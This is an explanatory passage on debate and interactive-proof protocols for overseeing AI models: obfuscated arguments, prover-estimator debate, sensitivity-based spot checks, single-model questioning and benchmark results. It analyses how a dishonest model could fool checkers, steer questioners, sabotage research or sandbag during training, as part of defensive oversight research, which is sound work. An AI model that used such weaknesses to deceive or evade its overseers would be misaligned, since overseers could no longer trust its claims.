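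A second change deals with claims that depend on each other. Alice denies that RSA-2048 has a factor below X and also denies that it has one above X, but Bob knows that it has one or the other. If he gives each denial a 50% chance of being true, he seems to accept a 25% chance that both are true, which he knows is impossible. Under the new rules, both debaters answer each of Alice's questions assuming that her previous answers were right. Bob can now say that there is a 50% chance of no factor below X and, if there is none below X, a 0% chance of none above it.

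These rules let Bob say what he knows, that Alice's claims can't all be true, even if he doesn't know which one is false. But Alice can raise the same doubt about a sound proof, and the judge still has to decide whom to believe.

Scoring the individual steps doesn't settle this quickly. Suppose one of Alice's 1,000 steps is wrong, and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. If the judge checks one at random, it will be correct 999 times out of 1,000, and Alice will score slightly higher than Bob because she is more confident. Bob scores much higher only when the judge checks the flawed step and recognises the error. With one error in a million steps, that would happen a thousand times less often. The scoring rule favours honesty on average, but the judge finds the error too rarely for the scores to be much help in a single debate.

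### Arguing about whether the argument is suspicious

Another commenter proposed that Bob start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. He would then only have to show that he couldn't be expected to find the wrong step, instead of having to find it.

Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next thing to try, but worried that Bob might be unable to justify his suspicion. An experienced physicist may feel that Alice's approach to a problem will get messy and that another would be cleaner. That feeling could be reliable even if it rests on hundreds of past problems that the physicist can't lay out for the judge. In the interview with Filan, Barnes imagined one debater saying that arguments about energy work better than arguments about forces, and the other claiming the opposite from their own experience. So an argument can succeed if it looks normal to the judge, even if it looks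 odd to every expert.

This answer is convincing when Bob has only intuition to offer, but sometimes he can test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. In the factoring example, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that he secretly choose two primes, multiply them and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain factors of the product. If she denies that there is a factor in an interval where he put one, he can reveal the factor and show that she claimed to know something she can't work out. He doesn't need to find a factor of RSA-2048 to do this.

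This works only if Alice can't tell Bob's number from the one in the debate and Bob can create a similar problem whose answer he knows. He can't do that for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions. A commenter pointed out that Alice's copy could say "I don't know". Her ignorance would count against her only if the judge knew that the two problems were about equally hard. According to the reply, nobody had found a useful way to formalise this.

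An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. This is easy with factoring, but a more hopeful commenter in the same discussion thought it might often be difficult, and that researchers might learn to recognise the situations where it is possible. The reply was that weaker versions are probably common. For example, if someone asks for the best of something, Alice can offer the best she has found so far, knowing that a longer search might turn up something better. Bob can usually beat her answer if he gets more computing power, so the organisers can test her answer by checking whether the result depends on who has more. Factoring is harder to deal with, because a search produces almost nothing useful until it finds a factor.

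## Protocols in which the challenger need not know the right answer

Bob knows that Alice's claims about RSA-2048 can't all be true, but he can't say which is false. Several protocols are designed to let a challenger win without giving a full correction. In one, Bob says that a probability is wrong without giving the right one. In another, he estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is, but doesn't have to identify a false one. In the most recent, he works out how much Alice's conclusion depends on each sub-claim, without having to judge whether any of them is true.

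Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind is an author of the papers behind all three protocols. The papers prove theorems and report no experiments, so they show what good players could achieve under certain assumptions.

### Disputing a probability

The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues deals with steps on which people disagree. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice follows a written plan, which tells her to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Raters won't agree about every study, so she reports how likely a rater is to call a study flawed. Each step then works like this:

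1. Alice reports a probability.
2. The debaters generate a random number together, which decides what goes into the record. If Alice reported 75%, "flawed" goes in 75% of the time.
3. Bob lets the step stand or aborts the debate.
4. If he aborts, the judge puts the question to human raters many times. If the share who answer "flawed" is close enough to Alice's figure, she wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

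If Bob never aborts, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

When Bob aborts, he asserts that a specific figure, 75%, is wrong. He doesn't have to say whether the right figure is 40% or 95%, or defend his objection further, because the raters settle the matter. But if he objects to an accurate figure, the raters will very probably confirm it and he will lose, so he can't abort freely.

The shared random number stops Alice from reporting honest probabilities and then pretending that the random outcomes went her way at every step. Each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random as long as at least one of them is random.

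#### The Lipschitz condition

The raters' answers give only an estimate of each probability, so Alice can misreport it slightly without Bob being able to prove it. Over a long computation, these small distortions could change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if no single judgment's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times that amount.

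Suppose the review reaches its conclusion only if all 100 studies pass, meaning they are judged sound. The conclusion is certain if every study is certain to pass, but its probability falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if each study passes with probability 99%. Lowering each study's probability by one percentage point therefore lowers the conclusion's by 63 points, so *K* must be more than 63. If the conclusion needed only a majority of the studies to pass, the same change would make almost no difference.

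The number of ratings the judge needs grows with *K*². For a computation with a million steps, the protocol saves work only if *K* is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. In the best case, *K* stays the same however long the computation gets, so the number of ratings does too, but that number is still large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge draw roughly 20 million samples at the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem in the proof checker Lean, using different constants. The result is best read as describing how the number of ratings grows.

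Under these conditions, a single debate leads the judge to accept a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Alice can also propose the plan herself, but then she must justify it step by step, and Bob can dispute those steps too.

Bob needs to be able to recognise a bad figure. As in the protocol for written computations, both debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately, and Alice must write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that submits a large change to some software. Under the 2023 protocol, the model would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

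### Prover-estimator debate

A debate that follows a single path through the argument avoids all this writing, but it is again vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduces prover-estimator debate, which changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to find a sub-claim whose probability he got wrong.

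The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw then produces "yes" with that probability. Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. Random draws turn these into "true" or "false" for each one, and an agreed rule combines the results into a verdict on the claim, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false.
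4. If the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, he pays her the difference, multiplied by that round's stake. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with a higher stake. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draws.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 40% probability and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the sub-claims make the claim true 70% of the time, she gains 0.3 of the stake on average. Bob therefore loses by contradicting himself, but only if Alice knows whether his estimate is too high or too low.

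#### Why an obfuscated argument stops paying

In the earlier logic example, exactly one of Alice's four statements was false, and neither debater knew which. Bob can now express this by giving the false conclusion *F* a probability of 0% and each statement a probability of 75%, linked so that exactly one statement is always false. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them.

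Her other option is to pick a statement and say that 75% is too low. If the statement is true, she gains 0.25 of the stake, and if it is false, she loses 0.75. Since each statement has a three-in-four chance of being true, her average gain is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Alice does no better by saying that 75% is too high. In this protocol, she can't gain unless she finds the false statement, whereas under the 2019 rules Bob lost because he couldn't find it.

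The general proof has the same form. For any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that produces probabilities she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. She then earns almost nothing from the debate rounds and is left with the opening reward, which she gets about as often as her answer is correct.

#### Stability

Bob may also be dishonest, for example by giving a true claim a probability of only 60%. To avoid contradicting himself, he needs probabilities for the sub-claims that also make the claim 60% likely. At least one of these must be too low, and an honest Alice picks the one that is furthest off. How far off it has to be depends on the argument.

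An argument is stable if small errors about the sub-claims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. If no sub-claim's probability is off by more than ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε, where the number ρ measures the argument's stability. If ρ = 4 and Bob's probability for the conclusion is off by 0.4, his probability for some sub-claim must be off by at least 0.1.

The rising stakes compensate for the shrinking error. If they quadruple each round, Bob loses as much for an error of 0.1 in the next round as for an error of 0.4 in this one. He can put off the loss by telling a smaller lie each time, but he loses at least as much when he returns to the truth or when human judgment settles the last claim. Lying reduces Alice's opening reward, but that reward has only a quarter of the first round's stake, so Bob still loses overall.

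Now suppose that the claim rests on 100 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. Bob gives the claim a 0% probability and says that exactly one sub-claim is false, which makes each of them 99% likely to be true. His figures are consistent, and each sub-claim's probability is off by only 0.01. When Alice challenges one, he corrects it to 100% in the next round and loses 0.04 of the first round's stake. But his lie has denied her an opening reward worth 0.25 of that stake, so he benefits from lying and the true claim loses.

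Raising the stakes a hundredfold each round would prevent this. But with three levels of sub-claims, the opening reward would then be one hundred-millionth of the last stake. An honest Alice earns only the opening reward against an honest Bob, so training would get almost no signal.

The protocol therefore needs stability for true claims to win, but not for false claims to lose. Alice must also be able to settle every sub-claim she puts forward. If she knows that a conclusion is true but can't settle the claims that would support it, she can't rely on winning.

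#### The kind of equilibrium

The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and the other player then chooses the best reply. If stable arguments exist for nearly all the questions and Alice can answer the sub-claims, then in every such equilibrium she answers all but a small fraction of the questions correctly. This guarantee is about the average and doesn't show that any particular verdict is right.

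Because Bob's best reply may depend in complicated ways on what Alice does, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends giving Bob several training updates for each of Alice's, so that she always trains against a strong opponent. It also suggests taking Bob's probabilities either from the likelihood that a language model assigns to "true" or from repeated samples of its answers.

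Finding such a Bob could be difficult. The proof shows that he exists by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has, so it doesn't give a practical way to build him. The bound on his computation also contains the factor 2²*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 256 for four sub-claims but about a trillion for twenty, so Alice would have to divide her argument into small groups of sub-claims.

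Prover-estimator debate gives a stronger training signal than ordinary recursive debate. Suppose a question of length 1,000 has a full argument of a million steps. If Bob picks sub-claims at random, training may need about a million debates to catch one flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of a thousand for a useful signal.

### A safety case that depends on stability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 based on prover-estimator debate. They imagine an AI agent in an offline data centre, doing research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days and sending back a paper. They want to show that the agent won't sabotage the research.

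Their argument rests on four claims: (1) training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, (2) an agent that plays well rarely gives false answers, (3) its error rate doesn't rise during use, and (4) the remaining errors can't add up to serious harm. Prover-estimator debate is meant to establish the second claim.

Since nobody can check this claim directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible line of argument to its end and has a simulated human judge decide each one. They suppose that this procedure would give mostly true answers, though it would take far too much computation to run. Debate then has to give the same answers with much less computation.

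However, training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, so debate reproduces a slightly distorted version of the procedure. The distortion makes little difference if the arguments are stable. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to show that the arguments are stable, and they leave the box for this evidence blank. One of their questions for experiments is whether stability is a problem in practice.

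They argue that instability needn't make the system unsafe, because the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question, though it would be of little use if many questions were unstable. The 2025 theorem, however, doesn't label individual answers this way. When stable arguments are missing, Alice's average payoff over many questions falls below a known threshold. Developers could tell from this average that training had failed, but a user couldn't tell from a single answer.

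Buhl and colleagues also point out that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't stop Alice from using a term in different senses in different sub-claims. They consider the overall argument fairly weak with current techniques, partly because it also needs evidence that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding successful strategies during training.

### Drawing a sub-claim at random

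Li and colleagues published a protocol in 2026 that covers the same stable arguments but requires less of Bob. In their example, an AI agent has done a social science study, and Alice has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are both correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption.

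If fewer than half of the papers really pass the test, at least 17 of Alice's 66 must fail it, since 66 − 17 = 49. Bob doesn't have to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false sub-claim. If Alice claims only 50 papers, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and his chance may be as low as 1 in 50.

#### Fractional block sensitivity

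Li and colleagues extend this reasoning to any agreed rule for combining sub-claims. They call a set *B* of sub-claims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. With 66 papers, any 17 form a sensitive set.

Fractional block sensitivity measures how thinly Alice can spread an error. Give each sensitive set a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more, so that for every sub-claim, the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

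maximise Σ *w*(*B*), subject to Σ *w*(*B*) ≤ 1 over the sets *B* that contain any given sub-claim.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the dual tells Bob how to choose. He gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1, and makes the total as small as possible:

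minimise Σ *t*(*i*), subject to Σ *t*(*i*) ≥ 1 over the sub-claims *i* in any given sensitive set.

The two programs have the same optimal value. In the example, Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. ρ, which measured stability in prover-estimator debate, is also an upper limit on this sensitivity.

The protocol has these steps:

1. Alice answers the question, breaks her claim into sub-claims and gives an answer to each. If these answers don't combine to give her main answer, she loses.
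2. Bob computes the sensitivity. If it exceeds the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
4. After *d* rounds, the human judge decides the remaining claim directly.

#### Why a false claim gets caught

Suppose Alice's main answer is false. Her answers to the sub-claims combine to give this false answer, whereas the true answers would combine to give the true one, so the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive set. Bob's weights for this set sum to at least 1, and his total weight is at most ρ, so he draws one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

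Alice then has to defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, the probability that she faces the judge with a false answer, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. An honest Alice whose argument stays within the limit never loses, whichever sub-claims Bob chooses. The organisers can therefore repeat the debate and reject her claim the first time she loses.

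The amount of work depends heavily on the form of the argument. If each of the 99 sub-claims rests on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. The table is based on an argument that has the same form at all three levels.

| Alice's claim at each level | Errors needed to reverse it | ρ | ρ³ | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
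| 66 of 99 sub-claims are true, and a majority is enough | 17 | about 4 | 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 sub-claims are true, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 sub-claims are true, and all are necessary | 1 | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

The 191 comes from 1 − (1 − 1/64)¹⁹¹ ≈ 0.95. Each run needs one human judgment, so 191 judgments replace nearly a million. In the last row, where every sub-claim is necessary, random checking takes more judgments than checking every sub-claim once. A conclusion that depends on all of *n* sub-claims has a sensitivity of *n*.

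Exaggerating doesn't help Alice. If she claims that all 99 papers support an assumption that needs only a majority, the sensitivity falls to 99/50, or about 2. But if most of the papers don't support the assumption, at least 50 of her 99 answers are wrong, so Bob is more likely to draw a wrong one.

#### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no method that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers can do much better than the protocol. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level and all the questions at the bottom are different, any such method that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ*ᵈ* human judgments. With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and 95% reliability, the minimum is 58 judgments, compared with the protocol's 191.

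The proof uses the weights that measure how thinly an error can spread. Whatever questions a checker tends to ask, it rarely asks about some sensitive set of answers at the bottom of the tree. Reversing all the answers in that set reverses the conclusion, but the checker can't detect this until it asks about one of them. This limit holds even if the checker has the whole tree and Bob is honest.

#### What Bob no longer has to do

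If the organisers repeat the debate enough times, honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning that each player does best by being honest whatever the other does. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, Bob's method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy. The guarantee also holds for each question, not only on average.

Bob's objection that an argument is too sensitive is a claim about the argument's form, which anyone can verify by solving the linear program, and he asserts nothing when he draws a sub-claim. A computer program with no knowledge of social science could therefore play his part, which makes the protocol more like a spot check than an argument between experts. A knowledgeable Bob can still choose a sub-claim that he knows is false, and letting him choose doesn't endanger an honest Alice.

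The computation can be hard because, for an arbitrary rule, the number of sensitive sets can grow exponentially with the number of sub-claims, although simple rules such as a majority have short solutions. People must also agree that the sub-claims bear on the conclusion in the way the rule assumes. Bronner couldn't settle this question of relevance with checkable facts. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify relevance, and they allow the rule to reject correct arguments whose structure is too hard to check.

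The judge's errors seem to be a more serious practical problem. The theorem assumes that human judgments are always right. If the judge wrongly rejects a true claim 1% of the time, an honest Alice has only about a 15% chance (0.99¹⁹¹) of surviving all 191 runs. The organisers could count her losses instead of rejecting her claim after the first. But a dishonest Alice might lose only about 2.5% of the runs, compared with 1% for an honest one, so telling them apart reliably would take many more runs.

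### Which arguments are stable

All three protocols work best when no small error can overturn the conclusion. Short arguments meet this condition even if every step is necessary. The tenant's deadline rests on three steps, so its sensitivity is only 3. Longer arguments need redundancy. In meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, researchers already test for it by dropping one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Software can also have redundancy if many tests cover the same behaviour and no single test has to be conclusive.

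Many claims that matter for safety aren't like this. The claim that a contract contains no costly error requires every passage to be right, and the claim that a program has no security hole is similar. But the claim that there is an error can rest on one example, which has a sensitivity of 1. So these protocols are much better suited to confirming a fault than to confirming that there are none, unless Alice can find another kind of evidence for her claim.

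#### Adding independent evidence

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that some fragile arguments can be made stable if each human judgment has enough independent support. Alice offers several pieces of evidence for each judgment and takes a majority vote. If 15 independent sources are each right two-thirds of the time, the majority is right about 91% of the time.

If the 15 sources all copied their answer from the same place, the majority is right only two-thirds of the time, as one source would be. The copying doesn't show up in either debater's reward, and the judge can't discover it just by asking about the sources one by one, so someone has to know where the evidence came from. The protocol is safe without stability, but once developers use voting to create stability, its safety also depends on the sources being independent. A developer who adds weak or copied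 evidence to help true claims win could also let false ones win.

Ordinary mathematics allows a more powerful method. According to the PCP theorem, any proof that a computer can check efficiently can be rewritten so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a real chance of exposing an error, because the rewriting spreads any mistake throughout the text. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this theorem also does not hold when the steps depend on a black box such as human judgment.

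#### True claims with fragile proofs

A true claim loses under the 2026 protocol if every argument Alice can find for it exceeds the limit. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can defeat a true claim by spreading small doubts over its sub-claims. Alice can't fix this by changing her answer, because the opposite answer is false. Her defeat therefore shows only that she had no sufficiently robust argument, and a judge would be wrong to treat it as evidence for the opposite answer.

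Sometimes a debater can find an argument for the same claim that is less vulnerable to a single error. To show that the tub in the iceberg debate doesn't overflow, she could give a derivation in which every step is necessary, but one bad step would ruin it. If she instead reported 20 separate trials with real tubs, one bad trial would hardly matter. Many conclusions in mathematics, law and software can't be supported by separate pieces of evidence in this way.

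The organisers can also raise the limit and do more runs. With ρ = 10 and two levels, catching a false claim with 95% probability takes 299 runs, which may be practical for an important question. With ρ = 100, it takes about 30,000.

To go further, Li and colleagues suggest using Bob's knowledge, since he can solve the same problems as Alice, or exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power. Another possibility is to stop treating human judgment as a black box, but they think it implausible that anyone could use its internal structure the way classical interactive proofs use the structure of a computation.

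## One model and one questioner: when passed checks justify acceptance

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob only has to draw one of Alice's sub-claims at random. The person deciding could draw it instead, which would leave one model and one questioner, the situation most users are in.

Zhang and colleagues worked out when such a user may accept a claim. The theories of debate treat human judgments as correct by definition. An earlier version of this protocol, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025), relied on an idealised questioner. The 2026 version allows for a person who sometimes misreads a record and an honest model that sometimes gives a useless answer.

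The review goes as follows:

1. The model makes a claim and gives its initial argument. The claim and any records it refers to stay fixed from then on. If the model revises its answer, a new review begins.
2. The person asks a first question, which is mandatory, so nobody can accept a claim on the strength of the opening argument.
3. The model replies, and the person checks the reply.
4. The person accepts the claim, rejects it or asks another question.
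5. If the person hasn't decided after an agreed number of rounds, the claim is rejected.

The person never has to say which step is wrong or what would be right. In the conference example, the organiser asks whether Lee can attend both sessions, and the model has to point to the two entries. If the times overlap, she rejects the schedule without drawing up a better one.

### Clarifying questions and evidence checks

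Suppose the organiser asks why the model put a panel so soon after the keynote. The answer may help her understand the schedule and decide where to look next. But a model with a faulty schedule could answer just as smoothly as a model with a sound one. Zhang and colleagues therefore count such a question as clarification, which uses up a round without adding to the case for accepting the claim.

An evidence check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. The organiser can create such a check by listing every requirement that a schedule without conflicts must meet. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or room may overlap. An event with four sessions in one room has ten requirements, four about availability and six about overlaps.

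In each round, she draws one requirement at random from the whole list and asks the model to cite the relevant records and compare the times. The check passes only if the citations match the original records and the requirement holds. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of the ten requirements fails, so each draw has at least a 10% chance of finding it. When she draws the requirement about Lee's two sessions, the check fails whatever the model answers, because the recorded times overlap.

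The model has no influence over what is checked or how the check turns out. The organiser writes the list of requirements before the questioning starts, picks one at random, and checks it against the original records. If the conversation determined what she checked, a persuasive model could steer her away from Lee.

She can still follow up on her suspicions. In each round, she picks a requirement at random with a probability fixed in advance, and otherwise asks about whichever one she likes. The model receives only the question, so it can't distinguish random picks from her own choices. However, each passed check then counts for less, because the guarantee relies only on the random picks.

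### The acceptance threshold

The calculation uses two numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly. With ten requirements, *q* is 0.9. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly. A false claim is sure to fail only if the check would expose it and the person makes no mistake, so its chance of passing is at most

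1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

If *c* is also 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. The formula is for the worst case, in which every mistake lets a false claim through.

The organiser keeps a running value for the evidence, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by the inverse of the combined bound, here 1/0.91, or about 1.1. A failed check sets it to zero and ends the review. She accepts the schedule when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is prepared to take of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. The probability that the schedule is right also depends on how often the model produces sound schedules, so a value of 20 doesn't mean that this probability is 95%.

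#### Soundness

The soundness theorem states that if the claim is false, the evidence reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses.

Suppose the schedule has a conflict and the evidence stands at 10. The next check passes with probability at most 0.91, which raises the evidence to 10/0.91. Otherwise, the evidence falls to zero. Its average value after the check is therefore at most

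0.91 × 10/0.91 = 10.

So the evidence for a false claim never grows on average. It starts at 1, so its average stays at 1 or below, even if the organiser stops whenever it reaches 20. It therefore reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, because reaching it more often would put the average above 1.

The limit of 0.91 applies in every round, whatever has happened before, so adapting to the organiser's questions doesn't help the model. The rounds don't have to be independent. The organiser may also give up at any point, as long as she accepts only at the threshold.

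The theorem covers a single review, though. If the model keeps revising rejected schedules and she keeps starting again, each review carries its own 5% risk. After 14 faulty schedules, the chance that she has accepted at least one could be above 50%.

#### Completeness

The completeness theorem needs a third number, *a*, the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply, meaning one that is truthful and contains what the person needs for the check. If a review without mistakes reaches the threshold in *K* rounds, and the limit allows that many, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least

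(*ac*)*ᴷ*.

This version of the formula assumes that *a* and *c* are the same in every round. Completeness depends on *a*, because a true claim can fail if the model cites the wrong record. A model defending a false claim gains nothing from bad answers, so soundness doesn't depend on *a*.

### Ten requirements

The table applies these formulas to the ten requirements, with a 5% risk of accepting a false claim and a model that always replies adequately.

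| Chance of carrying out a check correctly (*c*) | Highest chance that a false claim passes one check | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 32 | 3% |
| 99% | 0.901 | 29 | 75% |
| 99.9% | 0.9001 | 29 | 97% |

A person who gets nine checks in ten right has only about a 3% chance of getting through 32 checks without a mistake. The guarantee assumes that any mistake could cause a true claim to be rejected, but some mistakes would do no harm, such as misreading a time but still recording a pass. Her real chance of accepting a sound schedule is therefore probably higher than 3%, though the theory doesn't establish how much higher.

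Long interrogations therefore guard against false claims but make it more likely that true ones are rejected. Every question that might expose a conflict also gives the organiser or the model another chance to make a mistake. If the model's replies are adequate only 99% of the time, the guarantee in the second row falls from 75% to 56%. Fatigue adds to the problem because the same attention has to cover more checks. The organiser would do better to make each check easier, for example by displaying the two records side by side, than to ask more questions.

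With only ten requirements, she would do even better to check each one once, because random draws repeat some requirements and miss others. If she gets 99% of checks right, she will accept a faulty schedule at most 1% of the time and a sound one at least 90% of the time.

Random draws are still impractical when the list of requirements is longer. Zhang and colleagues consider 100 requirements and a person who carries out 90% of checks correctly. She needs 332 passes before she can accept a schedule, or 1,663 if only one question in five is a random draw. With a limit of 20 rounds, she rejects every schedule, including sound ones. The schedule example shows clearly how the protocol works, but it is a poor case for using it.

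### Checks that catch more

The protocol is more practical when a single check has a good chance of exposing an error. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B, gives a third, C. Freivalds' check, published in 1977, tests this without multiplying A by B. The person picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones and compares A(B*t*) with C*t*. If C has a single wrong entry, the check catches it only when *t* has a 1 in the corresponding position, which happens half the time. If C has several wrong entries, they can cancel out, but the check still misses them at most half the time.

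Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with directly multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices. They want to accept an incorrect product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

| Method | Highest chance of accepting a false product | Lowest chance of accepting a true product |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

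Only the five checks meet both targets. Four checks would accept too many false products, and six would reject too many true ones. But the comparison depends on assumed figures for how hard each task is for a person. If direct multiplication is half as hard as assumed, it also meets both targets and rejects fewer true products than the five checks do.

A questioner can also have a good chance of catching a false claim by keeping a secret. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic example in which a model claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The questioner secretly picks one, relabels its points at random and asks which network it came from. If the structures differ, a capable enough model can always tell. If they are the same, the relabelled copy contains no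 clue, so the model can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time and about a 3% chance of being right five times in a row.

Random checks of human judgments also have a good chance of detecting errors if a few wrong judgments wouldn't change the conclusion, as in Li and colleagues' protocol. Chen and colleagues build single-model protocols on this idea. Before the spot checks, the model sends a checksum, a short summary that commits it to one set of answers.

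They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-model protocol of this kind can work for every computation that consults a black box such as human judgment. If the result depends on every answer, the questioner has to check them all. The claim that a schedule has no conflicts depends on every answer in this way, which is why it needs so many random checks.

### Whether the model can supply the proof

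All these protocols need a model that can defend a true claim in the required form. Shu and colleagues tested this with Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 true claims that a model has to prove to a program that checks its messages exactly. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol proved an average of 62 claims. On the 40 claims that required several rounds, it averaged 21. In eight of those 40, it found the right method but still failed, for reasons such as breaking the rules of the exchange.

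Shu and colleagues chose difficult problems, so these results are a poor guide to how often a model would cite the wrong line of a timetable. But they show that a model's failure to prove a claim is weak evidence that the claim is false.

Training might make models better at this. In a prover-verifier game, a model learns to convince a weaker checker, which learns to tell good arguments from bad ones. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) developed a general framework for such games and tried it on a toy graph problem and on checking code. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

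However, the training makes models less accurate than those trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They propose training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check, without changing the answer. This could make a human questioner more likely both to get an adequate reply and to check it correctly.

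### Simulated questioning

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tried a looser kind of questioning on existing models. In Prover–Verifier Deliberation, a prover model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five sub-claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the most doubtful sub-claim. The prover can then add support or change its answer. In most runs, 12 turns without a verdict counted as a rejection.

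No humans took part in these simulations. The verifier also made no random draws and kept no running value for the evidence, so the results don't test the theorems. They show only whether an answer is more likely to be right if it stays the same after a model questions it.

The questions came from two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers expert knowledge in many fields, and the simulations used 513 of its multiple-choice questions. The table combines the results of Sedoc and colleagues with the later analysis by Zhang and colleagues.

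| Benchmark | Prover and verifier | Accuracy of answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of the rest | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
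| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

On GPQA, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was correct for the Claude and GPT pairs. It was a much weaker sign for the Gemini pair, whose rejected answers were nearly as accurate as its accepted ones. Haiku still rejected about a third of correct answers, and GPT-5.4-mini rejected nearly half.

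The same Claude pair did badly on HLE, where Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate. If so, a questioner may be most lenient on the subjects they know least about.

The figures also vary between sets of runs. In another set with Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA, Haiku accepted 77% of the answers unchanged, compared with 55% before, and 84.2% of these were right, compared with 93.5%.

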